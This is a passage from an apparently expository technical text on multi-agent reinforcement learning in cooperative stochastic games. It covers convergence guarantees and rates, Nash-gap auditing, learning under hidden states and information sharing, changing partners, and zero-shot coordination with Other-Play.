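updates. Here $n$ is the number of agents, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the largest number of actions, $\Phi_{\max}$ the maximum of the common function, and $D$ measures how much more often the agents can visit a state than start in it. In the two-state A/B game, with γ = 0.9, equally likely starting states and a normalised Nash gap of 0.05, this gives about a billion updates.

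Agents that don't know the game must estimate their gradients from play, and the number of updates then grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$. Each agent needs to see only the state and its own actions and rewards. But play must end with probability 1−γ after each step and restart from the starting distribution. Agents can then add up an episode's rewards without discounting, because the chance of stopping already gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, an episode lasts ten steps on average. A team that runs continuously, as in Baudin and Laraki's model, doesn't meet the restart condition unless its designers can reset it.

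Agents can converge faster in practice than the theory guarantees. Leonardos and colleagues simulated eight agents choosing among four locations, with two states and γ = 0.99. They used a step size of 0.0001, several thousand times larger than the theorem allows, and all ten runs reached the same pattern of play. With a step size of 0.001, the agents no longer converged consistently.

| Rule | What each agent needs | What the result concerns | Rate |
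|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth fictitious play (Baudin and Laraki) | State, everyone's actions, own rewards | Frequencies in the limit | No known general rate |
| Classical fictitious play, one state (Panageas and colleagues) | Payoff table, everyone's actions | Frequencies | Worse than exponential in the number of actions, in the worst case |
| Regularised leader, one state (Anagnostides and colleagues) | Expected payoff of each own action | Current strategies | At least exponential in the number of actions, in the worst case |
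| Natural policy gradient with entropy, one state (Cen and colleagues) | Expected payoff of each own action | Average Nash gap | About $1/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Policy gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | Exact gradient of own value | At least one update in the run | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Policy gradient from samples (Leonardos and colleagues) | State, own actions and rewards, episodes that end | At least one update, in expectation | $1/\varepsilon^6$ |

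The policy gradient guarantees don't identify which update produces strategies close to an equilibrium. Designers who rely on them have to measure the Nash gap during training and save the strategies with the smallest gap.

### Telling a plateau from an equilibrium

In the four-action spiral, the reward stays at 6 for 816 rounds, or 82% of the run up to that point. An auditor reading the reward chart would probably conclude that the team had settled on a poorer convention. Waiting for a fixed multiple of the elapsed time isn't a reliable test, because the plateaus grow. With eight actions, the last plateau takes up 93% of the 106 billion rounds.

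An auditor can use the Nash gap to distinguish the two, but the result depends on which strategies the gap is calculated from. For the agents' latest actions, the gap is exactly 1 on every plateau and 0 from round 990 onwards. For their frequencies over the whole run, it rises to about 0.40 near round 282, then falls to 0.19 by round 989, which could look like convergence. After the team reaches the optimum, this gap rises again to 0.36, and it stays above 0.05 until about round 23,000. Panageas and colleagues observed the same falls and jumps in their experiment. The auditor should therefore calculate the gap from current strategies as well as from the full history.

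Untried joint actions can also make a plateau hard to detect. When classical agents are earning a reward of 6, they have never played row 2 with column 3, so a gap estimated from their logs alone could be zero.

Strategies that have stopped changing aren't enough evidence either. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of an agent whose first action has always had a payoff of 1 and whose second has had a payoff of 0. If the payoffs swap after 1,000 rounds, the agent will keep choosing the first action for roughly another 1,000, getting 0 instead of 1 each time while its strategy hardly changes.

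At a positive temperature the ordinary Nash gap never reaches zero, so a gap that has stopped falling doesn't always indicate a plateau. In a random game with four agents and 20 actions each, Cen and colleagues found that at τ = 0.01 the agents approached the regularised equilibrium quickly but their Nash gap stalled, while at τ = 0.001 it became much smaller. The auditor can tell a plateau from the effect of temperature by also calculating the gap with the entropy bonus included. If that gap is close to zero, the agents are near a regularised equilibrium and the remaining Nash gap comes from the temperature. Otherwise, they are still learning.

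A gap of zero can be temporary if the equilibrium is unstable. In the one-state A/B game at τ = 0.1, the agents can linger near the equilibrium in which each chooses A 33% of the time. Small departures from it grow roughly as $t^{2.5}$, so a team that is 0.01 away after 1,000 rounds will be 0.1 away after about 2,500. An auditor can test for instability by slightly shifting the stored frequencies in a copy of the team and seeing whether they return to the equilibrium.

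## When actions or states are hidden

The convergence theorem assumes that every agent sees the current state and everyone's past actions, but in many teams agents can't see one or both. A warehouse robot may know where all the pallets are but not which commands its partners have just carried out, and a drone in fog may not know the state either. A different learning rule can still bring agents close to an equilibrium when they can't see each other's actions, but guarantees hold only under much narrower conditions when the state is hidden.

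### Learning from rewards alone

An agent that can't see its partners' actions can't compute their frequencies, so it can't run smooth fictitious play. Baudin and Laraki called finding an independent rule that converges in ergodic team games without this information a "challenging open problem". In 2026 Donmez and colleagues proved that their actor-dual-critic rule approximately converges in these games. The rule is payoff-based, meaning each agent learns only from the states it sees, its own actions and its own rewards.

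An agent can learn without seeing its partner's actions because it only needs to know the average reward for each of its own actions. In the one-state A/B game, if the partner chooses A 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.18 for B. The agent can learn both numbers from the rewards it receives, but the partner's strategy keeps changing, so old averages go out of date.

The rule deals with this by learning three things at three speeds. A fast critic estimates the value $q(s,a)$ of each of the agent's own actions in each state, an actor holds the agent's strategy $\pi$, and a slow critic estimates the value $v(s)$ of each state. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $R$ and reaches state $s'$. With rewards normalised as before, the updates are

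$$q(s,a)\leftarrow q(s,a)+\lambda\,\frac{(1-\gamma)R+\gamma v(s')-q(s,a)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

$$\pi(z)\leftarrow\pi(z)+\alpha\left(\text{br}_\varepsilon(q(z,\cdot))-\pi(z)\right),\qquad v(z)\leftarrow v(z)+\beta\left(\sum_b\pi(b\mid z)\,q(z,b)-v(z)\right).$$

The fast critic updates only its estimate for the action the agent has just taken, while the actor and the slow critic update every state $z$. The ε-greedy response $\text{br}_\varepsilon$ puts probability 1−ε on the action with the highest $q$ and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all actions. Dividing by $\pi(a\mid s)$ compensates for how seldom rare actions are updated. An action the agent takes a tenth of the time gets a tenth as many updates, each weighted ten times as heavily.

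All three step sizes shrink over time as powers of the step number. These are their values with the exponents that Donmez and colleagues used in their simulations, leaving out a constant factor on the slow critic:

| Component | Exponent | Step size at step 100 | Step size at step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast critic (λ) | 0.6 | 0.063 | 0.00025 |
| Actor (α) | 0.95 | 0.013 | 0.0000020 |
| Slow critic (β) | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0000010 |

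Because the strategies barely move while the fast critic learns, $q$ approaches each action's average payoff against the partners' current strategies. Smooth fictitious play computes the same kind of average from observed frequencies. The actors are then, in effect, replying to one another in the auxiliary game, which the slow critic keeps almost fixed in the meantime.

The extra components keep one unlucky step from changing the agent's behaviour much. In state 1, the earlier Q-learner valued A at 0.4055 and B at 0.3855, and a single mismatch reversed its preference. With the same values, an even strategy and λ = 0.1, the fast critic lowers the value of A even further, to 0.360, because it divides the step size by A's probability of 0.5. But the agent doesn't act directly on these values. With α = 0.01, each update that favours B lowers the probability of A by only about half a percentage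 point.

The agent also needs far less memory. In the earlier example with ten agents and two states, it stores eight numbers (four action values, two probabilities and two state values) instead of more than 6,000.

### The theorem and its conditions

Donmez and colleagues proved that in an identical-interest stochastic game, with probability 1, the Nash gap of the agents' current strategies eventually stays below or arbitrarily close to a bound proportional to ε. They wrote out the proof for two agents and say that it extends directly to more. An auditor has three conditions to check.

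For teams, the step sizes must fall in a narrow range. The actor's exponent must be at least 1.5 times the fast critic's, and the two must add up to more than 1.5. Both must also stay below 1, so the actor's exponent has to be above 0.9 and the fast critic's between 0.5 and two thirds. Choosing 0.7 for the fast critic and 0.9 for the actor, for example, loses the guarantee for teams.

The game must also meet the strong form of ergodicity mentioned earlier, which means it can move from any state to any other in one step. A game in which a robot moves around a grid fails this condition because the robot can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Donmez and colleagues leave weaker conditions to future work.

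Finally, the agents must choose ε-greedily, not by the logit formula. The proof, like the one for smooth fictitious play, depends on the team's estimated values not falling except by a limited amount. Each actor's movement must therefore never lower the agent's expected payoff:

$$\sum_a\left(\text{br}_\varepsilon(a)-\pi(a)\right)q(s,a)\ge 0.$$

This always holds for ε-greedy choice. Every action keeps at least its share of ε, and the ε-greedy response has the highest payoff among all strategies that respect this minimum. But it can fail for the logit response. Suppose A is worth 0.5 and B 0.3, and the agent currently chooses A 95% of the time. At τ = 0.1, the logit response chooses A only 88% of the time, so moving towards it lowers the payoff from 0.490 towards 0.476.

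Baudin and Laraki avoid this problem by counting the entropy bonus as part of the value. That would be hard to do here, because an agent can't calculate the entropy of its partners' strategies if it never sees their actions.

### How much the error bound promises

On the original reward scale, without the factor 1−γ, the bound on the Nash gap is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound comes from treating exploration as part of the environment. In a modified game where, with probability ε, the environment replaces each chosen action with a random one, the strategies approach an exact equilibrium. An agent in the real game could gain a little more if it stopped exploring. On any one step, this changes its reward by at most $2\varepsilon\max|r|$ and its expected future value by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma\max|r|/(1-\gamma)$. Adding these two amounts and summing over all steps,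 with discounting, gives the bound.

The table below compares the bound with the actual gap for the two-state A/B game, where the largest reward is 1. The last column assumes that both agents have settled on A and explore at rate ε = 0.01.

| γ | Bound on the gap | Largest possible total reward | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |

At γ = 0.99 the bound is uninformative, because it allows a gain of 200 when the total reward is at most 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is informative only if ε is below (1−γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The actual gap is about 0.5% of the largest total in both rows, so an auditor should measure the gap rather than rely on the formula.

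The guarantee is still more practical than the one for the entropy term in that it lets agents explore far more often. To guarantee a normalised gap of 0.05 at γ = 0.9, smooth fictitious play needed a temperature so low that an agent that had settled on B tried A about once in 160 million visits. With the corresponding ε of 0.0025, the agent tries A once in 800 visits.

However, more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to a better convention. In the one-state game at ε = 0.01, two agents that have settled on B try A in the same round only about once every 40,000 rounds. When they do, each receives a reward of 1 but can't tell that its partner's choice made it possible. The fast critic then averages that reward with the many rounds in which A earned nothing.

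Donmez and colleagues simulated three agents with three actions each in a three-state game with random rewards, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.002. Over ten runs of ten million steps, the average Nash gap fell below the bound, which was at most 0.1 on a scale where the largest total is 5. The rule did about as well as an existing method for potential games. However, the simulation isn't a clean test of the three speeds, because it multiplied the slow critic's step size by ten. With these exponents, the slow critic then moved faster than the actor for almost the entire run. The rule apparently still works under these conditions, but the simulation never reached the stage that the theorem describes.

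### A hidden state and two private signals

The actor-dual-critic rule still requires every agent to see the state. Suppose instead that two agents cannot see the state, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and then guesses the state. The team scores 1 if both guess right and 0 otherwise.

If the agents pool their signals, they score 0.8 on average. Both signals are right 64% of the time, and the team then scores. The signals disagree 32% of the time. The agents learn nothing from them in those cases, so they settle on a common guess, which is right half the time. It would be enough for one agent to send its signal to the other, because both could follow that signal and be right 80% of the time.

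Without communication, each agent needs a rule for using its own signal. These are the team's expected scores:

| | Agent 2 follows its signal | Agent 2 always guesses 0 | Agent 2 always guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 follows its signal** | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **Agent 1 always guesses 0** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 always guesses 1** | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

The team scores highest, 0.64, when both agents follow their signals. But always guessing 0 is also an equilibrium. If agent 2 always guesses 0, the team can score only when the state is 0, so agent 1 should guess 0 even when its signal is 1. If just one agent starts following its signal, the score drops from 0.5 to 0.4. This is the same problem as the A/B problem, except that the conventions are about how to use information rather than which action to take.

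If the signals were right only 70% of the time, following them would give 0.49, and the best private rule would be to ignore them. Pooling them would still give 0.7. An auditor who finds a team ignoring its signals therefore can't conclude that it has learned badly without knowing how accurate the signals are.

With a single guess, this is an ordinary one-state team game whose actions are rules for using a signal. In longer games, there are quickly too many rules to treat each one as an action. An agent that receives a binary signal on each of five steps can face 62 signal histories, counting all lengths, so it has $2^{62}$, or about 4.6 billion billion, deterministic rules.

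### The general problem and its worst case

The standard model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Like an identical-interest stochastic game, it has a common reward and transition probabilities that depend on everyone's actions. But the state is hidden. Each agent receives only its own observation at each step, and its strategy maps its history of those observations to an action.

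*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) examines how hard it is to decide whether a team can earn at least a given total reward within a fixed number of steps. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the state is visible. If the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete for one agent, which probably rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. For two or more agents, it is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP), so no polynomial-time algorithm can exist, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time.

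Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares on a grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the environment penalises them if the two tiles could not belong to the same valid tiling. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their strategies describe a complete valid tiling. Even a short game can therefore require a very large strategy. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the environment needs only 40 steps to reveal the positions bit by bit, but a strategy must specify tiles for more than a million squares.

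The problem stays this hard for three or more agents even if their observations together always reveal the state, because the agents can't combine those observations.

These results are about computing the joint optimum when a planner knows the whole game. An equilibrium can be much easier to find, as the example of agents who ignore their signals shows. So the worst-case results don't rule out a guarantee of convergence to an equilibrium, but any method guaranteed to find the optimum for all such teams would have to be extremely slow on some of them.

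### Why beliefs diverge and memory matters

A single agent facing a hidden state can summarise its history as a belief, a probability for each possible state, and use that to choose its actions. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that teams generally have no such summary. In 32% of rounds of the guessing game, one agent assigns state 1 a probability of 80% and the other assigns it 20%. To choose well, each must also estimate what the other saw. An agent with signal 1 can calculate that its partner has the same signal with probability 0.68. In a longer game, the agent must consider every history its partner might have had, and the partner's actions also depend on the partner's beliefs about the agent.

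Memory can partly make up for the lack of communication. Suppose the state stays fixed and each agent receives three signals before guessing. An agent that follows the majority of its signals is right 89.6% of the time, and both agents are right 80.3% of the time, slightly more often than if they pooled one signal each. Agents that respond only to their latest signal are both right only 64% of the time.

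This is why an agent can't use its latest observation as the state in smooth fictitious play. The two agents would record the same step under different "states", so their counts would no longer match. The theorem also requires the current state to determine the chances of the next one, and the latest observation wouldn't do this because earlier observations contain information it lacks. Storing the whole history would fix this second problem, but the agent would then never return to the same table entry within a run.

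### When a short memory is enough

Old observations sometimes stop mattering. Suppose the state in the guessing game switches with probability 0.3 between steps. One agent remembers everything and puts 90% on state 1, while another has just lost its memory and puts 50% on it. If both then receive a signal of 1 after the next possible switch, their beliefs become 88.6% and 80%. After a second such step they are 88.3% and 86.7%, so the memory loss now makes little difference.

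In *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) base a guarantee on this property, which they call filter stability. It requires the distance between any two beliefs to shrink by at least a fraction ρ at every step, whatever the agent does and sees. For this to hold, the state has to change enough and the observations have to be noisy enough. The noise is needed because an accurate signal can magnify a small disagreement. If two agents assign probabilities of 1% and 5% to a state, and a signal that is right 99% of the time then indicates that state, their probabilities rise to 50% and 84%.

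Their other main assumption is decoupled dynamics. Each agent observes only its own local state, which only its own actions affect, and the agents interact solely through their rewards. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that this kind of independence also reduces the worst-case complexity of planning from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the state. It leaves open the case where they do not. The two-state A/B game does not have decoupled dynamics, because both agents' actions determine the next state.

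Under these assumptions, each agent can treat its last $m$ observations, with the actions in between, as if they were the state. It then learns in rounds:

1. It keeps its strategy fixed for many episodes, choosing a random action a small fraction of the time.
2. For each window and action, it averages the rewards and counts which window came next.
3. It works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action in each window.
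4. It shifts its strategy part of the way towards the best action in each window.

The agents don't communicate while they learn, but they must agree in advance to use the same algorithm. In the last step, they shift only partially because they could cycle if they all switched completely at once.

In a game of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, judging a strategy by its value in the window game introduces an error of at most

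$$4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}.$$

For 100 steps and ρ = 0.5, a window of 17 observations brings this below 1, out of a possible total of 100. But with two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 8.6 billion such windows.

The theorem states that, with high probability, at least one round produces strategies within a chosen Nash gap δ, even against an agent that remembers everything. It covers potential games, including teams with a common reward. The number of samples and the computing time are at most

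$$\left(\frac{\kappa NHAO}{\beta\delta}\right)^{O\left(\rho^{-1}\log\frac{A}{\beta\delta}\right)},$$

up to a factor for the required confidence. Here $N$ is the number of agents, $A$ and $O$ are the largest numbers of actions and observations per agent, and β is the smallest probability of any observation in any local state. The constant κ measures how much more often a best reply would visit some window than the learning agent does, and the theorem assumes that it is bounded. Such a bound is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ, but more slowly than an exponential. The number of agents appears only in the base, so the cost doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the team. It can still grow steeply. With ρ = 0.5, two actions and β = δ = 0.1, doubling a team in a long game multiplies the bound by more than 100 million.

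Jordan and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on two games. In one game, two users share a radio channel for six steps, and each has a queue that holds at most one packet. A user's reading of its own queue is right only 55% of the time. Transmitting a waiting packet brings a reward, but every transmission carries a penalty and simultaneous transmissions interfere. Each round used 100,000 episodes, and the researchers could compute exact Nash gaps. The gap fell by a factor of ten to a hundred within about 20 rounds and then levelled off. Longer observation windows lowered the final gap up to a length of five, but adding a sixth observation made no difference.

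The theory explains very little of this success. Filter stability holds in the game with ρ of only about 0.004, so for a window of five the error formula gives 142, even though the game's value is at most 6. The theorem then requires agents to remember the whole game, and a gap of 0.1 requires more than 10²⁸ episodes per round.

In the other game, two agents cross a small grid through a narrow passage, losing points whenever they share a cell. Each sees its true cell half the time and a random one otherwise. When the agents used only their latest observation, they never learned to reach the goal reliably, and their combined return stayed around −19. The return rose to about 5.15 with two observations and 5.32 with three. Filter stability fails in this game because the goal is absorbing, so the result is evidence only about the algorithm, not the theorem.

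Neither game has identical interests, since each agent would prefer the other to hold back, but both satisfy the potential condition. A team with a common reward would satisfy it automatically. Its designers would still have to check that the dynamics are decoupled, which is the assumption most teams are likely to violate.

### Sharing some of the information

Where agents do affect one another's states, the main remedy is to let them communicate. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) defines an information structure as a record of who knows what, and when. Agents may share everything immediately or after a delay of $k$ steps, share in batches every $k$ steps, or share nothing.

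Sharing signals one step late still keeps much of the benefit. Suppose the state in the guessing game switches with probability 0.1 between steps, and both agents know both signals from the previous step. If those signals agreed, which happens 68% of the time, they match the current state with probability 0.853, so both agents should guess what the old signals indicated and ignore their new ones. If the old signals disagreed, each agent should follow its new signal, and they succeed with probability 0.64. The average success probability is 0.78, compared with 0.64 for agents that never share.

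The agents use their shared history to choose a rule, and each applies the rule to its private signal. Because both see the same history, their rules always match. This spares them endless guessing about each other's beliefs, apart from the latest observation. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) uses the same idea, but with only the last few steps of shared history, to learn approximate equilibria of cooperative games in quasi-polynomial time. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that the method's complexity grows exponentially with the number of players.

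Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, let the agents also decide what extra information to share, at a cost. Their algorithm finds strategies close to the joint optimum, not just an equilibrium, in quasi-polynomial time for several sharing arrangements. It needs the following conditions:

- **Informative observations.** Different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different predictions of what the agents will jointly observe. In the guessing game, the predictions differ by 60% as much as the beliefs do.
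- If one agent's action affects what another later observes, the second agent must know what the first one knew when it acted. The researchers call this a quasi-classical information structure, and sharing with a one-step delay satisfies it.
- Agents decide what to send using only what everyone already knows. Otherwise silence could carry a message, as when an agent speaks up only if its signal is 1, and finding the best use of such codes is NP-hard.
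- Agents don't share or reuse past actions that had no effect on the state, and any change in beliefs about the state must alter what the other agents can expect to observe, even with one agent left out.
- The choice of rules at each single step must itself be a tractable problem.

Liu and colleagues proved, or cited an earlier proof, that the problem can become intractable if any one of the first four is missing. This result contrasts with the one based on filter stability, because adding noise to the sensors moves a designer closer to one guarantee and further from the other. The computation also chooses all the agents' strategies jointly, so the result applies to a team with a common planner and doesn't show that independent learners would find the same strategies.

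Liu and colleagues ran the algorithm on two small benchmarks. In Dectiger, two agents try to hear which of two doors hides a tiger. Grid3x3 is a navigation task. All agents shared their information with a one-step delay and could share additional information without delay for a penalty. Each score is the total reward minus these penalties, averaged over 20 runs.

| Extra sharing | Dectiger, 4 steps | Dectiger, 10 steps | Grid3x3, 4 steps | Grid3x3, 10 steps |
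|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 3.31 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| At a cost of 0.1 per item | 1.33 | 3.37 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| At a cost of 0.05 | 1.44 | 3.51 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| At a cost of 0.01 | 1.54 | 3.69 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| Everything, free | 1.57 | 3.87 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Lowering the penalty for communication mostly helped, but removing it entirely gave the worst score in the ten-step grid task. More information can't lower the best achievable reward, because the agents could ignore it, so the learning must have failed there, perhaps because complete sharing creates many more histories to learn about. When training time is limited, sharing everything isn't necessarily the safe choice.

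### Testing whether agents use their observations

A team's good score on a task with hidden states doesn't prove that it has learned to cope with them. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) describes agents that learned together and settled on conventions that depended neither on their observations nor on their memory, because the tasks didn't require more. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) cites a similar finding for a popular set of StarCraft battles, many of which a team can win with a fixed sequence of actions. It proposes measuring separately how much agents depend on their history, on private information and on coordination with one another.

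An auditor can run a simple version of such a test by replacing the agents' observations with random ones and comparing the scores. In the guessing game, the score of a team that follows its signals would drop from 0.64 to 0.25, while that of a team that ignores them would stay at 0.5. The auditor can also test whether the agents use their history by clearing their memories before they act. In the version with three signals, this would lower the score of a team that relies on the majority from 0.80 to 0.64.

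## When co-players change

The convergence theorem covers a fixed group of agents who all follow smooth fictitious play forever. Real teams change, for example when an operator replaces a robot, an update alters how a partner behaves, or an agent drops out. Convergence doesn't depend on the starting frequencies, so if the changes eventually stop, the theorem applies from the last one onwards, provided that everyone then follows the rule with the same continuation payoffs. But the theorem puts no limit on how long recovery takes, and it doesn't apply if the changes never stop.

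### Replacing a partner

Suppose an agent in the one-state A/B game has played $N$ rounds with a partner who always chose A, and a new partner who always chooses B then takes over. After $m$ more rounds, the agent estimates that its partner chooses A with probability $N/(N+m)$. It switches to B when this falls below 0.375, which takes

$$m=N\left(\frac{1}{0.375}-1\right)\approx 1.67N$$

rounds. After 1,000 rounds with the old partner, the agent needs another 1,667 to adjust to the new one, and the team earns nothing in any of them. With several states, the agent has to relearn in each state separately. In the two-state game the old belief lasts longest in state 1, where a team that matches on A spends 80% of its time but a mismatched team only 50%.

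A shorter memory solves this problem. If the agent moves its estimate 5% of the way towards each new observation, the estimate after $m$ rounds is at most $0.95^m$, which falls below 0.375 after 20 rounds, however long the earlier partnership lasted. But the convergence proof no longer applies, and chance mistakes would eventually make a settled team switch from one convention to the other and back.

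Designers who know when a partner changes can avoid this trade-off. An agent can discard its beliefs about the old partner and keep its estimates of rewards and transitions. If it restarts with an even belief that counts as one round, it switches to B after a single mismatch. With several states, all the agents should also restart the step counter for their continuation payoffs. If a team in the two-state game moves from A to B after 1,000 steps, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, restarting the counter cuts the time these payoffs take to lose half of their excess from about a million steps to about 500.

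Copying works even better if the newcomer will follow the same rule. Teammates' tables differ only by reward noise, so a newcomer with a copied table behaves almost exactly as the departed agent would have, and the team loses nothing.

Agents are not always told when a partner changes. In a team settled on A at τ = 0.1, a partner chooses B about once in 22,000 rounds, so three Bs in a row are overwhelming evidence of a new partner or a fault. An agent could reset its beliefs after such a run, but its designers would have to cap the number of resets to keep the convergence guarantee, because false alarms would otherwise recur forever.

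### Pairing agents from different teams

Suppose one team has settled on A and another on B, and one agent from each forms a new pair. The new pair scores 0 because the first agent chooses A and the second chooses B, although their old teams earned 1 and 0.6. At τ = 0.1, random choices raise the pair's average score only to about 0.003.

If both agents keep learning, the outcome depends on how long each played before they met. The agent from the A team switches to B after 1.67 times as many rounds as it played before. The agent from the B team switches to A after only 0.6 times as many, because A becomes the better choice once its partners have chosen A in 37.5% of its rounds. If each played 1,000 rounds before they met, the pair scores 0 for 600 rounds and then settles on A. But if the B team played more than about 2.8 times as long as the A team, the pair settles on B, the worse convention.

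An auditor can check for this problem by training the team several times and swapping agents between the runs. The self-play score is what agents earn with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score is what they earn with partners from other runs. If, over many runs, half end on A and half on B, self-play averages 0.8 but cross-play averages only 0.4.

### A partner with another temperature or rule

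The guarantee can still hold when the agents' temperatures differ, but if the game has several states, each agent needs to know its partner's temperature to compute the common entropy bonus.

The equilibrium changes if both agents use τ = 0.1 and a partner with τ = 0.5 replaces one of them. If the team had settled on A, its reward falls from 1 to 0.88, because the new partner chooses B 12% of the time. If it had settled on B, the new partner initially chooses A about 23% of the time. This leads the other agent to choose A more often too, which makes the new partner choose it even more. At these temperatures there is no longer an equilibrium in which the team mostly chooses B, and it eventually earns 0.88 instead of 0.60. Leonardos and Piliouras found that one agent's exploration had a similar effect in their smooth form of Q-learning.

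A retrained partner is in effect a new partner, so the auditor should ask which agents it trained with. If engineers retrained it with frozen copies of its teammates, it faced an ordinary single-agent problem and should have learned to respond well to their convention. If they retrained it in a new team, it may have learned a different convention. If they also changed its reward, the agents may no longer share an objective.

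If the partner switches to a different learning rule, the theorem no longer applies, because the partner may lower the target that the others are raising.

### Agents that join or leave

A change in the number of agents creates a new game. When a third agent joins the two-state A/B game, the number of joint actions in each state rises from four to eight, and the old reward and transition estimates don't cover the new joint actions. The theorem can apply to the new game once agents stop joining or leaving, but the agents need new tables.

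Beliefs formed with the old team can also keep agents from adapting to a new one. In the earlier three-agent game, the reward is 1 if all choose A, 0.6 if all choose B and 0 otherwise. Suppose two agents have chosen A together for 1,000 rounds when a third joins that always chooses B. With exact best replies, the first two never switch, and the team earns 0 forever. Each has only seen the other choose A, so it expects nothing from B, while A would still earn a reward if the newcomer ever chose it. At τ = 0.1, the first two learn to choose B. Once they expect almost nothing from either action, they choose nearly at random, see each other choose B, and start to prefer it. After about 730 rounds, each chooses B 86% of the time.

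*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) models teams that change more often. At the start of each episode, a procedure outside the designers' control draws a team that mixes their own agents with unfamiliar ones, in varying numbers. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) also studies temporary teams of varying size. Its measure of how well the members fit together works for any number of agents. Smooth fictitious play has no counterpart to either approach, because each agent's tables are built for a fixed list of partners.

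### What one agent can guarantee alone

Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for a single agent holds whatever the partner does, but only in one-state games. It limits regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by repeating its best single action against the same partner actions:

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a,b_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,b_t).$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the actions of the agent and its partner in round $t$. With Shannon entropy, average regret per round eventually falls to at most τ times the natural logarithm of the number of actions. This bound is about 0.07 in the A/B game at τ = 0.1.

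This guarantee allows long runs without reward. After 1,000 rounds of matching on A and 1,667 of mismatching with the new partner, the agent has earned 1,000. It would have earned the same by always choosing A or always choosing B (0.6 × 1,667), so it has no regret, even though it earned nothing in the last 1,667 rounds.

The limitation is clearer when partners are replaced regularly. Suppose a partner who always chooses A and one who always chooses B alternate every 1,000 rounds, starting with A. The agent's belief that its partner will choose A never falls below 0.5, so it always chooses A and earns 0.5 per round on average, again without regret. An agent with a constant step of 0.05 adjusts to each change within 20 rounds and earns 0.79. Baudin and Laraki also point out that no-regret algorithms fail to reach Nash equilibria in some finite games.

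With several states, even defining regret is harder. In a one-state game, an agent can use the record of its partner's actions to calculate what another action would have earned. In the two-state game, another action might have led to a different next state, and the record doesn't contain what the partner would have done there. The partner might also have learned something different. Baudin and Laraki's theorems for several states require all players to follow the rule.

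If the partner's strategy is fixed, more can be proved, because the partner is then part of the environment. Donmez and colleagues proved that a single agent using logit-Q dynamics learns a nearly best reply to partners who always take the same action in a given state, even if their rewards differ from its own. The result covers only the versions in which each agent decides independently when to revise its action, since a partner with a fixed strategy wouldn't take part in a turn-taking scheme. With γ = 0.9, the agent's loss is at most about 21 times the error in its Q-values.

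Logit-Q agents also adjust quickly, because they respond to a partner's latest action. If an agent revises its action on a tenth of visits and has accurate values for every joint action, it needs about ten visits on average to follow a new partner from A to B. The proof doesn't cover partners who randomise or learn. Donmez and colleagues also note that newly formed teams may struggle to start with equal Q-values, as the main theorem requires.

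### Cooperating with a stranger from the first move

These rules all need time to learn about a new partner. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked how to train agents that don't have this time, a problem they called zero-shot coordination. The agents' designers know the game and can agree on a training method, but not on the strategies it produces.

In one example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but two agents from separate training runs choose the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one both can identify from the rules alone.

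Other-Play finds this solution by randomly relabelling the game for one of the agents during training. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $J$ is the team's expected return, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the agents' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. A strategy that depends on arbitrary labels scores badly because the partner's labels keep changing.

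Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, so they rely on hints. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, and Other-Play used these swaps as its relabellings. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.97 | 2.52 |
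| Baseline and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Baseline and predicting the status of cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score greatly overstated how well it would do with people.

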